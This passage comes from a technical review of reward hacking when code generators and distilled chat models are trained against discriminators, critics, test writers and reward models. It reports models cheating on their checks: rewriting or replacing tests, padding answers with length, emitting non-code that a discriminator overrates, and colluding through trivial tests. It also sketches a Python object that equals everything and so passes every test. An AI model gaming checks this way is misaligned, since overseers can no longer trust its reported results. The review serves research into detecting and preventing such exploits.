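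In the Stanford experiment, a parser would have rejected the Russian example and also the program with the wrong bracket, which Li and colleagues present as a success. Using a parser would narrow the task to programs that parse but fail their tests, which is arguably closer to the original aim, because a bug that a parser catches is not a hard one.

A parser would reject most text that isn't code, but a very large number of worthless programs would still parse. Python allows Cyrillic letters in names, so a function header followed by a single Russian word is valid syntax, and the program fails only when someone calls the function. A header followed by a sentence in quotation marks is also valid.

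Li and colleagues also suggest combining the edit-distance constraint with a measure of similarity in structure or types. This would make it harder to score well with a header and little else. But if the reward is a sum and the term from D is uncapped, an output that D overrates enough can still make up for a low similarity score.

A simpler change, replacing −log(1 − D) with D itself in the reward, would remove the incentive in the hypothetical case. The checkpoint's typical output would then earn 0.17 + 3.00, or about 3.2 as before. Non-code with e = 0.3 could earn at most 1 + 0.36, however badly the discriminator overrated it. The generator would lose little guidance on ordinary outputs, because at D = 0.17 the logarithmic version rises only about 20% faster than D does. Li and colleagues chose the logarithm to amplify values close to 1, where an error by the discriminator distorts the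 reward most.

### Whether more exploration would find more exploits

Their last proposal is to renew exploration after each discriminator update, using either an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, or a count-based bonus, which rewards outputs that have rarely occurred before. They reason that a generator that always makes the same few changes can't find new bugs once the discriminator has learned to recognize the old ones.

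The discriminator is least reliable on new outputs. An exploration bonus makes the generator sample more of them, and reinforcement learning then makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Some of these may be subtle bugs, but others will be text that the discriminator overrates, and the bonus does not distinguish between the two.

Evidence from another kind of coding task suggests that this is a real risk. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied training runs in which a model could get full reward by solving a programming problem or by exploiting a loophole. In most runs, the prompt named the function that would test the solution but did not show its code, so the model could write its own, easier version. Sampling more outputs per problem could reduce the number of training steps before at least half of the outputs used the loophole. They attribute this to rare exploits turning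 up sooner and then being reinforced. The parallel with an entropy bonus is only partial, because the loophole was in the test program and they drew more samples without making each one more random.

Deng and colleagues also found that training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come late, when few honest solutions succeed and little competes with the exploit. Something similar may have happened in the Stanford run. Once the discriminator recognized most ordinary bugs, buggy code earned almost no reward from it, and non-code outputs that it scored highly stood out more.

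Entropy bonuses can also destabilize training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models to move through small grid worlds whose visible reward differed from the designers' real goal. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 did not stop the exploits. With a coefficient of 0.1, training became unstable and the models produced incoherent text. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. If the same holds for code, a bonus strong enough to change the generator's behavior might itself lead it to produce non-code, which the discriminator overrates.

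Count-based bonuses can reward randomness more directly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can either inspect its surroundings or keep a randomly changing display running. The display keeps producing observations with low counts, so over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection. Random characters would have the same advantage in code generation, because a long enough string of them is new every time.

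One way to limit the problem is to reward novelty only when an output passes some other check. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, gives a diversity bonus only for correct answers and caps it, since diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. Hard negatives must fail their tests, so correctness can't be the check for them. The nearest equivalent would be to give the bonus only when the program parses and remains close to the reference solution.

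Exploration can also stop reward hacking when the exploit is a familiar output. *SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and found that it earned good rewards by copying the original query. *SAGE* added a penalty for copying and prompts that asked for alternatives, to force the model to try other rewrites. The Stanford generator similarly returned 44 exercises unchanged, and more varied sampling might well have helped there. But it was also already producing some gibberish, which an unrestricted novelty bonus would have rewarded too.

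## Code generators trained against learned critics and test writers

The Stanford generator's reward came from a discriminator's score, and nothing checked whether that score was right. Code can be checked by running it. A learned opponent can propose an input on which a program should fail, and a computer can run the program on that input to see whether it does. The opponent still chooses what to check, but the program's behavior determines the result.

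Earlier systems paired code generators with discriminators that scored programs without running them. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022) introduced CompCoder, whose discriminator predicted whether a program would compile. In *Two Birds with One Stone* (2023), the discriminator was a code search model, which scores how well a program matches a written description. A compiler can check exactly whether a program compiles. Running the program on well-chosen inputs gives strong evidence of whether it matches the description, though no tool can determine this exactly.

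### Checking a critic's claims by running the code

In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a code generator against a critic, a second language model that looks for bugs. The generator writes eight programs for each programming problem. The critic receives the problem and one program, reasons about what might be wrong, and writes an input meant to make the program fail. It does this twice per program and doesn't have to give the correct output.

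A validator runs each input through the program and through a reference solution. The critic has found a bug if the outputs differ or the program crashes, but not if the outputs match or the reference solution can't process the input. Both models then train with DPO. The generator learns to prefer programs that survived over ones that failed on the same problem, and the critic learns to prefer inputs that exposed a bug over ones that didn't.

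In one problem, the generator had to write a function that resizes a grid of pixels. Its program returned a blank grid of the new size, which erased the existing picture. Before training, the critic's test resized an empty grid, which the program handled correctly. After training, its test enlarged a filled two-by-two grid, which exposed the bug.

If the reference solution is right, this arrangement restricts errors in the measured reward to overestimates. Let R(y, c) be 1 if program y gives the right output on input c, and 0 otherwise. A correct program has R = 1 on every input, so the true reward of y is the minimum of R(y, c) over all inputs. The critic searches for an input that attains this minimum. R(y, c) can't be below the minimum for any input the critic picks, but it is above the minimum when the critic misses a bug.

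Reinforcement learning still exploits a weak critic's overestimates, but only programs that give the right output on the critic's inputs can benefit. For example, a function header followed by Russian characters would earn no reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two others from an earlier project, AceCoder. AceCoder-Rule rewards programs for passing a fixed set of tests. AceCoder-RM uses a frozen reward model that scores programs without running them. The reward model learned from about 300,000 pairs of better and worse programs. The table gives the average of nine scores on public coding benchmarks for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

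| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCoder-RM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC scored highest of the three methods while training on 2,000 problems, 9% of the number available to the other two. Its lead over AceCoder-Rule, which uses fixed tests, is less than one point, but it ran only 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule.

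Training against the reward model lowered seven of the base model's nine scores. For the Instruct model, five scores rose and four fell. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and point to the Instruct model's drop from 91.5 to 89.0 on HumanEval, a difference of four of the benchmark's 164 problems. The base model's results are better evidence that training hurt performance, but reward hacking also requires the reward model's scores to have risen, and the paper doesn't report those scores for code. The reward model may have been inaccurate from the start, because it was trained on pairs labelled by noisy tests.

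### What happens when the critic stops learning

In another run, the researchers froze the critic while the generator kept training. Over three rounds, the share of the critic's proposed inputs that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The generator had apparently learned to avoid the bugs that the frozen critic looked for, rather than to make fewer mistakes overall. It ended up slightly worse on HumanEval (92.1 against 93.3, a difference of two problems), and the frozen critic's inputs had become minor variations on earlier ones.

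A parallel experiment on short biographies shows a stranger exploit. The critic picked out a claim that was probably false, and the validator checked it against Wikipedia.

| Training of the biography writer | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
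| Critic that keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

With a frozen critic, the writer achieved the highest share of correct facts partly by stating fewer facts. The verdicts were sound, but the reward did not account for facts the writer left out. When the validator returned random verdicts, the benefit of training disappeared, so a critic is of little use without a reliable check on its claims.

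For code, the check depends on the reference solutions. The training set had none, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated them with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the two models they were training, and kept those that passed the existing tests. If a reference solution has an undetected bug, the critic can earn reward by finding an input for which a correct program gives a different output. The same can happen when a problem doesn't specify the correct behavior for an input, such as a grid of negative width. Reference solutions from GPT-4o, a model from a different family, gave almost the same average (56.5 against 56.6), which suggests that errors specific to one family had little effect.

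### Rewarding a model for writing tests

Three other projects train a model to write complete unit tests, each with an input and an expected output. This creates a new exploit, because a model rewarded whenever a program fails its test could write wrong expected outputs, which every correct program would fail to match. All three projects therefore run each test on a reference solution, but they use the result differently.

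Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call their method UTRL. The test writer receives only the problem and writes a set of about 12 tests. UTRL discards the invalid ones, runs eight sampled programs on the rest, and computes the reward

0.85 × (share of programs that fail at least one valid test) + 0.15 × (number of valid tests / max(number of tests, 12))

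For example, if the valid tests catch four of the eight programs, the first bracketed term is 0.5. The code writer's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. Training alternates between the two models.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, also let the test writer read the program it is testing, so that it can aim at particular weaknesses. It must write exactly five tests. If p is the share of tests that the program passes, the code writer earns p and the test writer earns

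0.5 × (share of its tests that are valid) + 0.5 × (1 − p)

When a test's expected output is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test. The mistake lowers the validity part of the reward, but a hard input still counts towards the other part.

Code-A1 also keeps a Mistake Book, a store of past tests that the code writer failed on each problem. Once a problem has such tests, the code writer's reward becomes the average of its pass rates on old and new tests, and the test writer gets a higher reward for new tests that are harder than the old ones. Without the Mistake Book, the average coding score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.95 to 55.78. Each stored test has a failure count that drops when the code writer passes the test, and Code-A1 deletes the test when the count reaches zero, so an old bug could return unnoticed.

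In *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a test writer receives a problem and a buggy program and writes a single test. It earns equal rewards for giving the correct expected output, exposing the bug, and following the required format, but it can earn the reward for exposing the bug only if the expected output is correct. The buggy programs come from GPT-4o-mini, which is not trained further and so cannot learn to hack a reward. GPT-4o-mini writes ordinary solutions to the problem, and the training program looks for one that passes the current test but fails the human-written tests. *ATGEN* uses ordinary solutions rather than deliberate bugs so that the test writer learns from realistic mistakes.

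### Why one model might collude with itself

Training one model to write both the code and the tests would take fewer resources, but Wang and colleagues argue that such a model could write trivial tests that its own code is sure to pass.

Suppose all the tests are valid and the program passes a share p of them. Under the reward formulas, the code writer earns p and the test writer earns 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p), for a total of 1 + 0.5p. The total is 1.5 when the tests are trivial (p = 1) and 1.0 when the program fails every test (p = 0). A single model that benefits from the total should therefore write trivial tests. A separate test writer receives only its own reward, which falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as p rises from 0 to 1.

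Whether a single model would learn to collude depends on how training assigns rewards. GRPO, which Code-A1 uses, compares each set of tests with other sets for the same program. If that comparison uses only the test writer's reward, hard tests still score higher than trivial ones, even when the same network also writes the code. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a single model would collude, because their single-model baseline prevents it by hiding the program from the model while it writes tests.

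| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter code writer | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.21 |
| Fixed human-written tests | 56.23 |
| One model in both roles, program hidden from the test writer | 55.88 |
| Two models, program hidden from the test writer | 55.00 |
| Two models, program visible to the test writer (Code-A1) | 56.95 |

Using two models brought no gain when the test writer could not see the program. The improvement came from letting the test writer read it, and separate models are a way to make this safe if collusion is a real danger. The advantage was smaller with 7-billion-parameter models, where Code-A1 scored 70.72 and the single-model baseline scored 70.39.

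### Valid tests can be worthless

Checking tests against a reference solution stops a test writer from being rewarded for tests that expect wrong answers, but it doesn't make the tests useful. For example, a test that adds 1 and 1 is valid but will catch almost no bugs.

Lee and colleagues ran into this problem with their validity reward. When they divided the number of valid tests by the number of tests written, a single trivial test could earn the full reward, and the model collapsed to writing a few trivial tests. The minimum of 12 in the denominator discourages very short test sets, because a lone valid test then earns only one twelfth. The model hacked the original reward even though the formula contained no learned score. The valid tests were counted correctly, but the share of valid tests was a poor measure of a good test set.

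The opposite mistake is to reward only difficulty. The table shows UTRL's results as the weight on catching faulty programs increased. The last column gives the accuracy of programs selected from a pool of candidates using the tests.

| Weight on catching faulty programs | Valid tests | Accuracy of the chosen programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 12.4% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 12.3% |

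Even at the best setting, more than 40% of the tests were invalid. Without the reference solution to filter them out, the code writer would have lost reward for many correct answers.

Code-A1 also tested a version in which the test writer produces only inputs and the reference solution supplies every output, as in RLAC. The code writer's average score barely changed, from 56.95 to 56.59, but the test writer's accuracy at writing complete tests fell from 27% to 11%. Training the test writer to predict outputs is therefore worthwhile only if someone wants to use it on its own afterwards.

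It is hard for a test writer to both expose bugs and predict the correct output, because the inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases whose correct output is difficult to work out. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewarded inputs for exposing bugs, whether or not the expected output was right, 63% of the inputs could expose a bug but only 45% of the expected outputs were correct. When they rewarded only complete, successful tests, 48% of the inputs could expose a bug and 68% of the expected outputs were correct. The share of tests that were both correct and successful stayed near 30% under both rewards.

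### How much the changing opponent adds

The results in all these papers suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on the code generator competing with a critic or test writer that also improves, even though each paper presents that competition as its central idea.

To measure the quality of generated tests, Lee and colleagues had a model write 32 programs for each competition problem and kept the one that passed the most generated tests. They then checked the chosen programs against the dataset's own tests, about 200 per problem.

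| Tests used to choose the program | Chosen programs that were correct |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after one round of UTRL | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after two rounds | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| The dataset's own tests | 20.3% |

In the first round, the test writer trained against a code writer that had not yet changed, and this round accounted for 4.0 of the 5.1 points gained. The code writer then trained against the new tests. The tests caught a smaller share of its programs afterward, and the corresponding reward fell from 0.626 to 0.375. A second round of training for the test writer raised the reward to 0.447, and a third round added nothing notable.

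In ATGen, most of the improvement came from training on a fixed set of buggy programs. Reinforcement learning on that set raised the share of correct, bug-exposing tests from 14.4% to 34.0%, and searching for harder programs raised it to 37.0%. Wang and colleagues froze the tests that their trained test writer had produced and trained a new code writer on them. It scored 56.75, only 0.2 below the code writer trained in the full contest with the test writer.

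A frozen set of valid tests is a safer target than a frozen discriminator, because a program can pass it only by giving the right outputs on those inputs. This may be why updating the opponent matters less when the opponent writes tests. The code writer in UTRL reached 15.3% accuracy on new problems, close to the 15.9% it reached when trained on the dataset's own tests. When trained on tests from GPT-4o, it stayed below 12%.

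Such tests still depend on reference solutions for their safety. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, classes UTRL as dependent on reference programs during training, though its test writer can work without them later. ATGen's best test writer gives a wrong expected output about one time in four. Without a reference to catch those errors, its tests become another learned reward, and a code writer could be rewarded for reproducing the test writer's mistakes.

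### Reward models that score code without running it

Large software projects often lack good tests, and running the ones they have can be slow, so researchers have trained reward models to score code without executing it. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) presents one for coding agents, which are language models that explore a codebase, edit files and try to fix a reported problem over many steps. The reward model takes the record of those steps and the final change, and estimates the probability that the agent solved the problem.

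Developers commonly evaluate a reward model by having it choose the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues found two early versions with nearly equal results on this test. Model A's choices raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points, and model B's raised it by 4.5. When each was used as the reward for reinforcement learning, the generator trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

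Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts, and B was much worse than A at scoring the full set. B's AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.095 lower than A's. B's scores were also badly calibrated. They didn't match the actual rate of success, and their average calibration error was three times as large as A's.

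Accuracy at ranking all the attempts predicted stable training, while accuracy at picking a winner did not. But this compares two models that also differed in their training data. Both learned from 20,000 examples, but the ratio of successes to failures was 2:1 for A and 1:4 for B. A's examples came from a mixture of agents and datasets, while B's came from a single dataset and from agents other than the one in training. Any of these differences could explain why B failed on the outputs that appeared during reinforcement learning.

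Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that a calibrated reward model gives the same average update as the true outcome, but this isn't correct in general. If an agent solves 40% of its problems, a reward model that scores every attempt 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but the agent can't learn from those scores which attempts to repeat. Calibration helps only if the model also separates good attempts from bad ones. They also measured calibration on another model's attempts, so even an excellent result wouldn't show whether the scores stay calibrated on the kinds of attempts that appear only during training.

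Having the reward model choose from more attempts can reveal some of these weaknesses before reinforcement learning begins. For reward models with fewer than 5,000 training examples, choosing from a larger pool sometimes made the result worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt that the model overrates, and the model may then choose that attempt over a better one. This test takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, but it covers only attempts that the agent already makes.

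Their final system combines the reward model's score, s, with test results. An attempt earns 1 + s when it passes, s when it fails, and s − 0.5 when the agent doesn't finish. Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never outscore one that passes. The trained agent solved 54.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. The agent can still learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, because when every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards for finished attempts differ only in s.

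Without tests, training on the learned score gave faster progress early but weaker results later. On four other benchmarks, the resulting agent was about as good as one trained on tests alone. A reward model that was similarly good at picking the best solution, but worse at ranking and calibration, led to much lower scores, such as 15.0 instead of 31.3 on Terminal Bench, which measures how well agents work in a command line.

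*RM-RF* (2026) applies the same idea to unit tests. Its reward model predicts whether a test will run, cover more code and catch more planted bugs, without executing anything. A test writer trained on those predictions could again earn reward for tests that only look useful.

### What running the code leaves unchecked

A program's test score doesn't reflect behavior that the tests never examine. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function that should list every distinct set of three numbers adding up to a target. Their code writer's solution passed all eight human-written tests, but it returned the same three numbers more than once when given the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0. The trained test writer learned to produce lists with many repeated values, which exposed the mistake.

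A test writer can expose a flaw in a program only if the program's output differs from the reference solution's. Two programs can return the same output even if one is hard to maintain, leaks a password or deletes a file. UTRL stops any test that takes longer than ten seconds, so a very slow program fails, but a program that takes nine seconds gets the same reward as one that takes a tenth of a second.

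A model can also attack the program that runs the tests. Deng and colleagues' models replaced the function that was supposed to test them. Code-A1 uses Python's equality operator to check whether a function's result matches the expected answer. Python lets programmers define what equality means for new kinds of object, so a function could return an object that counts as equal to everything and pass every test without solving the problem. There is no sign that Code-A1's code writer discovered this, but a model that did would get full reward. UTRL's tests compare printed text, which rules out this trick.

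## Chat models distilled against a frozen or an updated discriminator

Tests can show whether a program works, but no such check exists for most chat answers. A developer can instead use distillation, which trains a smaller model, the student, to write answers similar to those of a strong model, the teacher. The simplest form fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers, so the student gets no feedback on the answers it writes itself.

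In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains a student model on feedback from a discriminator. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but not token probabilities. They trained a student against a discriminator that kept learning, and then against a frozen one. With the frozen discriminator, reward hacking began after about 300 steps.

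### Learning from the teacher's text alone

Let y_T be the teacher's response to a prompt, y_S the student's response, and D the discriminator's raw score. Both networks act on

V = E[−log sigmoid(D(y_T) − D(y_S))]

The discriminator is trained to lower the loss V by scoring the teacher's response above the student's. V is 0.13 when the teacher's response scores 2 points higher than the student's, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The student is trained to raise V, using GRPO with D(y_S), the discriminator's score for the student's response, as the reward.

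The discriminator starts with the student's weights and an extra output that produces the score. Ye and colleagues trained for three passes over 200,000 prompts with responses from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which took about 2,400 steps. In the first pass, a warm-up, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' responses apart. In the other two passes, the student writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO updates the student using the discriminator's scores. The discriminator then trains on the same eight responses, each paired with the teacher's. Training also includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001.

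GPT-4o wrote reference answers and scored each model's answers against them, with a score of about 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real user conversations, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 after GAD and 50.6 after fine-tuning alone. The teacher scored 51.7.

### Freezing the discriminator

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the student for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained the discriminator on the student's responses for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. The student soon wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, although the teacher's answers to the LMSYS test prompts average 329. The researchers saw no sign of hacking with the updated discriminator.

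The frozen discriminator had plenty of training but no negatives from later versions of the student, so nothing lowered the scores of the long answers once they appeared.

The claim that GAD is stable needs some qualification. For every experiment, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose response length was "within an acceptable range", which they don't define. This rule would have excluded any checkpoint with very long answers, so the evidence of stability has to come from the training run itself. They describe that run as stable for thousands of steps, but only about 1,600 of the 2,400 steps were adversarial.

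On the LMSYS test prompts, GAD lengthened the answers of all five students by 11% to 36%, even at the selected checkpoints, while fine-tuning alone shortened them slightly. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439, a third longer than the teacher's. The added length could be a mild form of the same exploit, or it could come from choosing checkpoints by GPT-4o's scores if GPT-4o rates longer answers higher.

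### A discriminator with eight features

It is hard to see why a discriminator with billions of parameters scores long answers highly. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. This discriminator represents each answer as eight numbers: another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of its topic, and its length. The raw score is a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their products.

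The student was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, some written for adults and some for children. Each audience had its own discriminator. A language-model judge compared the final students with the original Qwen model.

| Discriminator | Mean length at start (tokens) | Mean length at end | AUC at end | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
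| Frozen | 574 | 1,480 | 0.076 | 58.1% |
| Updated | 553 | 648 | 0.54 | 85.8% |

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned student won 79.0% of its comparisons. Training against the frozen discriminator therefore made its answers much worse, and training against the updated one made them better. The decline is stronger evidence of reward hacking than long answers alone.

AUC here is the probability that a random GPT-5.1 answer scores above a random student answer. The AUC of 0.076 means the student's answer scored higher in about 92% of pairs. A student that matched GPT-5.1 would give an AUC of 0.5, so a value far below that is a warning sign of reward hacking. A developer can compute the AUC without measuring answer quality.

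The exploit worked because both discriminators gave positive weight to length and to its square. In the adult version, those two terms add about 2.4 to the raw score when an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, enough to raise D from 0.5 to 0.91 before counting length's interactions with the other features. The reward was log D, which can't exceed 0, but this ceiling gave little protection because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

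The updated discriminator kept the answers short using the same eight features, so the frozen one failed because it lacked data. Refitting the weights was enough once the negatives included the long answers.

Updating the discriminator made little difference when it had no access to length. The fine-tuned student won 83.7% of comparisons after training against a frozen discriminator and 84.6% after training against an updated one. Length also stayed under control when training began from the original Qwen model, even with a frozen discriminator that had access to it.

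One possible reason is that fine-tuning had already removed most of the differences that the discriminator could measure. Its AUC was only 0.52 at the start of the updated run, compared with 0.83 for the original model. With so little real improvement left to reward, longer answers may have been the easiest way to score higher. GAD's student had also been fine-tuned before it was trained against the frozen discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues say that updating the discriminator stopped this exploit but doesn't guarantee protection against others.

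### Starting both models at a similar level

Updating the discriminator helps only if its scores carry useful information from the start. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing or changing parts of GAD. The last column of the table shows the average score on three other sets of prompts.

| Student | Training | LMSYS score | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
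| 7 billion | GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion | GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3 billion | GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | GAD with a cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion | GAD with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, GAD did no better than fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues explain that the discriminator was too far behind the student to give informative feedback. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator could tell the two models' outputs apart too easily.

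Replacing GAD's pairwise loss with the cross-entropy loss from the original GAN removed most of GAD's advantage. Cross-entropy trains the discriminator to classify each response separately, whereas the pairwise loss trains it to compare two responses to the same prompt. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, which may be why the pairwise loss suits it better.

A larger discriminator didn't help either, so the default one probably had enough capacity. But the differences are around a point, and small ones could be due to chance.

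### Exploits that appear between updates

An updated discriminator can penalize an exploit only after the student has started using it. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) records what happens during this delay. The student solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution file and a test file, and it could cheat by rewriting the test. Its reward was the discriminator's score, D, if the solution passed the returned test, and zero otherwise.

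Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to nearly zero as the discriminator continued to train. At the end of training, the student cheated about 1% of the time. Students trained on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the student.

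This correction depends on cheating being uncommon in the demonstrations that the student was imitating, where it appeared in about 10% of examples. If most of the demonstrations had included rewriting the test, the discriminator would not have learned to score it low.

Updating the discriminator can also make the student swing between extremes. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the student's response length oscillated widely. Presumably the student kept moving towards whichever length scored well, and each update then lowered that length's score. Damani and colleagues made training steadier by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text, which hid the length. They say they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

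### Keeping earlier failures among the negatives

A discriminator can also forget an old exploit once it drops out of the latest negatives, and the student can then return to it. Ma and colleagues address this forgetting with a replay buffer of earlier responses, which they call persistent negatives. The discriminator's negatives then come from the mixture

q = (1 − ρ) × π + ρ × h

where π is the current student's distribution of responses, h is the distribution in the buffer, and ρ is the share taken from the buffer. They set ρ to 0.5.

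In the earlier example, where the teacher produces type A 80% of the time and the student 20%, the ideal log-ratio score puts A ahead of type B by log 16, or 2.77. If the buffer contains equal numbers of each type, the mixture is 35% A and 65% B. A's lead then falls to log 7.43, or 2.01, because the score depends less on the latest version of the student.

This smaller lead alone would not change the student's training, because GRPO's standardization cancels the size of the gap when a group has only two distinct scores. Ma and colleagues note that the buffer matters only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing.

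That can happen with three kinds of response. The figures below are hypothetical and describe a student that used to hallucinate often but has recently switched to refusing.

| Response | Teacher | Current student | Buffer | Ideal score, latest negatives only | Ideal score with half from the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hallucinated | 5% | 1% | 45% | 1.61 | −1.53 |
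| Refusal | 5% | 49% | 5% | −2.28 | −1.69 |

When the discriminator trains on only the latest negatives, hallucinations score highest because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. Training the student on these scores would make hallucinations more common again. A discriminator that adjusted instantly would stop rewarding them once they reached the teacher's rate of 5%, but a real one lags, so the student can overshoot that rate. With the buffer, correct answers score highest.

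The buffer in the experiments held 4,096 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a teacher response and a student response. Half of each discriminator batch came from the buffer. These comparisons replaced fresh ones, so the discriminator did no extra training, and the student still learned only from its own latest responses. The buffer covered 16 of the 748 steps in the main run's adversarial phase. If the student stopped producing a failure for longer than that, the buffer would no longer contain examples of it. In the earlier chat experiment by Gao and colleagues, the discriminator kept negatives from every past round.

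Ma and colleagues compared their buffer method with standard GAD using two student models, three language-model judges and four sets of prompts. They trained each student three times with each method. Averaged over the prompts, the buffer method's gains were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. All 24 comparisons favored it, but they are far from independent because they share prompts and student responses.

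In one run, they also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the current student's.

| Negatives | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Updates with accuracy below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest responses only | 0.894 | 0.414 | 6 |
| Half from the buffer | 0.903 | 0.461 | 1 |

Accuracy below 50% means the student's responses usually scored higher than the teacher's, as they did with Wiliński and colleagues' frozen discriminator. Here, even without a buffer, accuracy fell below 50% at just six of 748 updates, and only briefly. The buffer made training somewhat smoother, but this doesn't show that it prevented reward hacking. Ma and colleagues also caution that each discriminator faced a different student, so the accuracies don't isolate the buffer's effect on the discriminator.

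### Student responses with nearly equal scores

A discriminator can accurately separate the teacher's responses from the student's and still rank the student's own responses poorly. GRPO depends entirely on that ranking. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that GAD's pairwise loss doesn't encourage good ranking and can even discourage it.

Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given mean student score, the loss is lowest when all the student responses score the same. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2. If two student responses both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If they score 1 and −1, their mean is still 0, but the average loss rises to 0.181.

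When the scores in a group have a tiny spread, GRPO's standardization turns small scoring errors into full-sized rewards and penalties. In a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread at that step. This share stayed about the same throughout adversarial training. Sampling more responses doesn't solve the problem, since doubling the number per prompt for another student only reduced the share from 8.0% to 6.8%.

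Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes each group's scores towards eight values spaced like points from a bell curve around the group's mean. They also standardized the scores and raised their magnitude to the power of 1.5 before computing the student's update. This keeps the order but gives more weight to large differences. A response 1.5 standard deviations above the mean then counts about five times as much as one 0.5 above it, instead of three times.

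| Discriminator and reward | Score after one adversarial epoch | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Spacing term only | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| Power of 1.5 only | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

With both changes, fewer than 2% of groups had a very small spread, and in all of those the eight responses were identical.

The spacing term targets the same spread in every group, so it may create false differences in a group of eight equally good answers. The power of 1.5 also strengthens the reward for whichever response stands out most, which could be an exploit that the discriminator overrates. But the higher scores suggest that the added differences were mostly useful in these runs.

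### More discriminator updates for each student update

GAD updates its discriminator once for every student update. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single update can leave the discriminator under-trained relative to the policy, which makes the rewards it gives noisy and open to hacking. Their method, R-AIRL, learns to score worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions and trains a policy on those scores.

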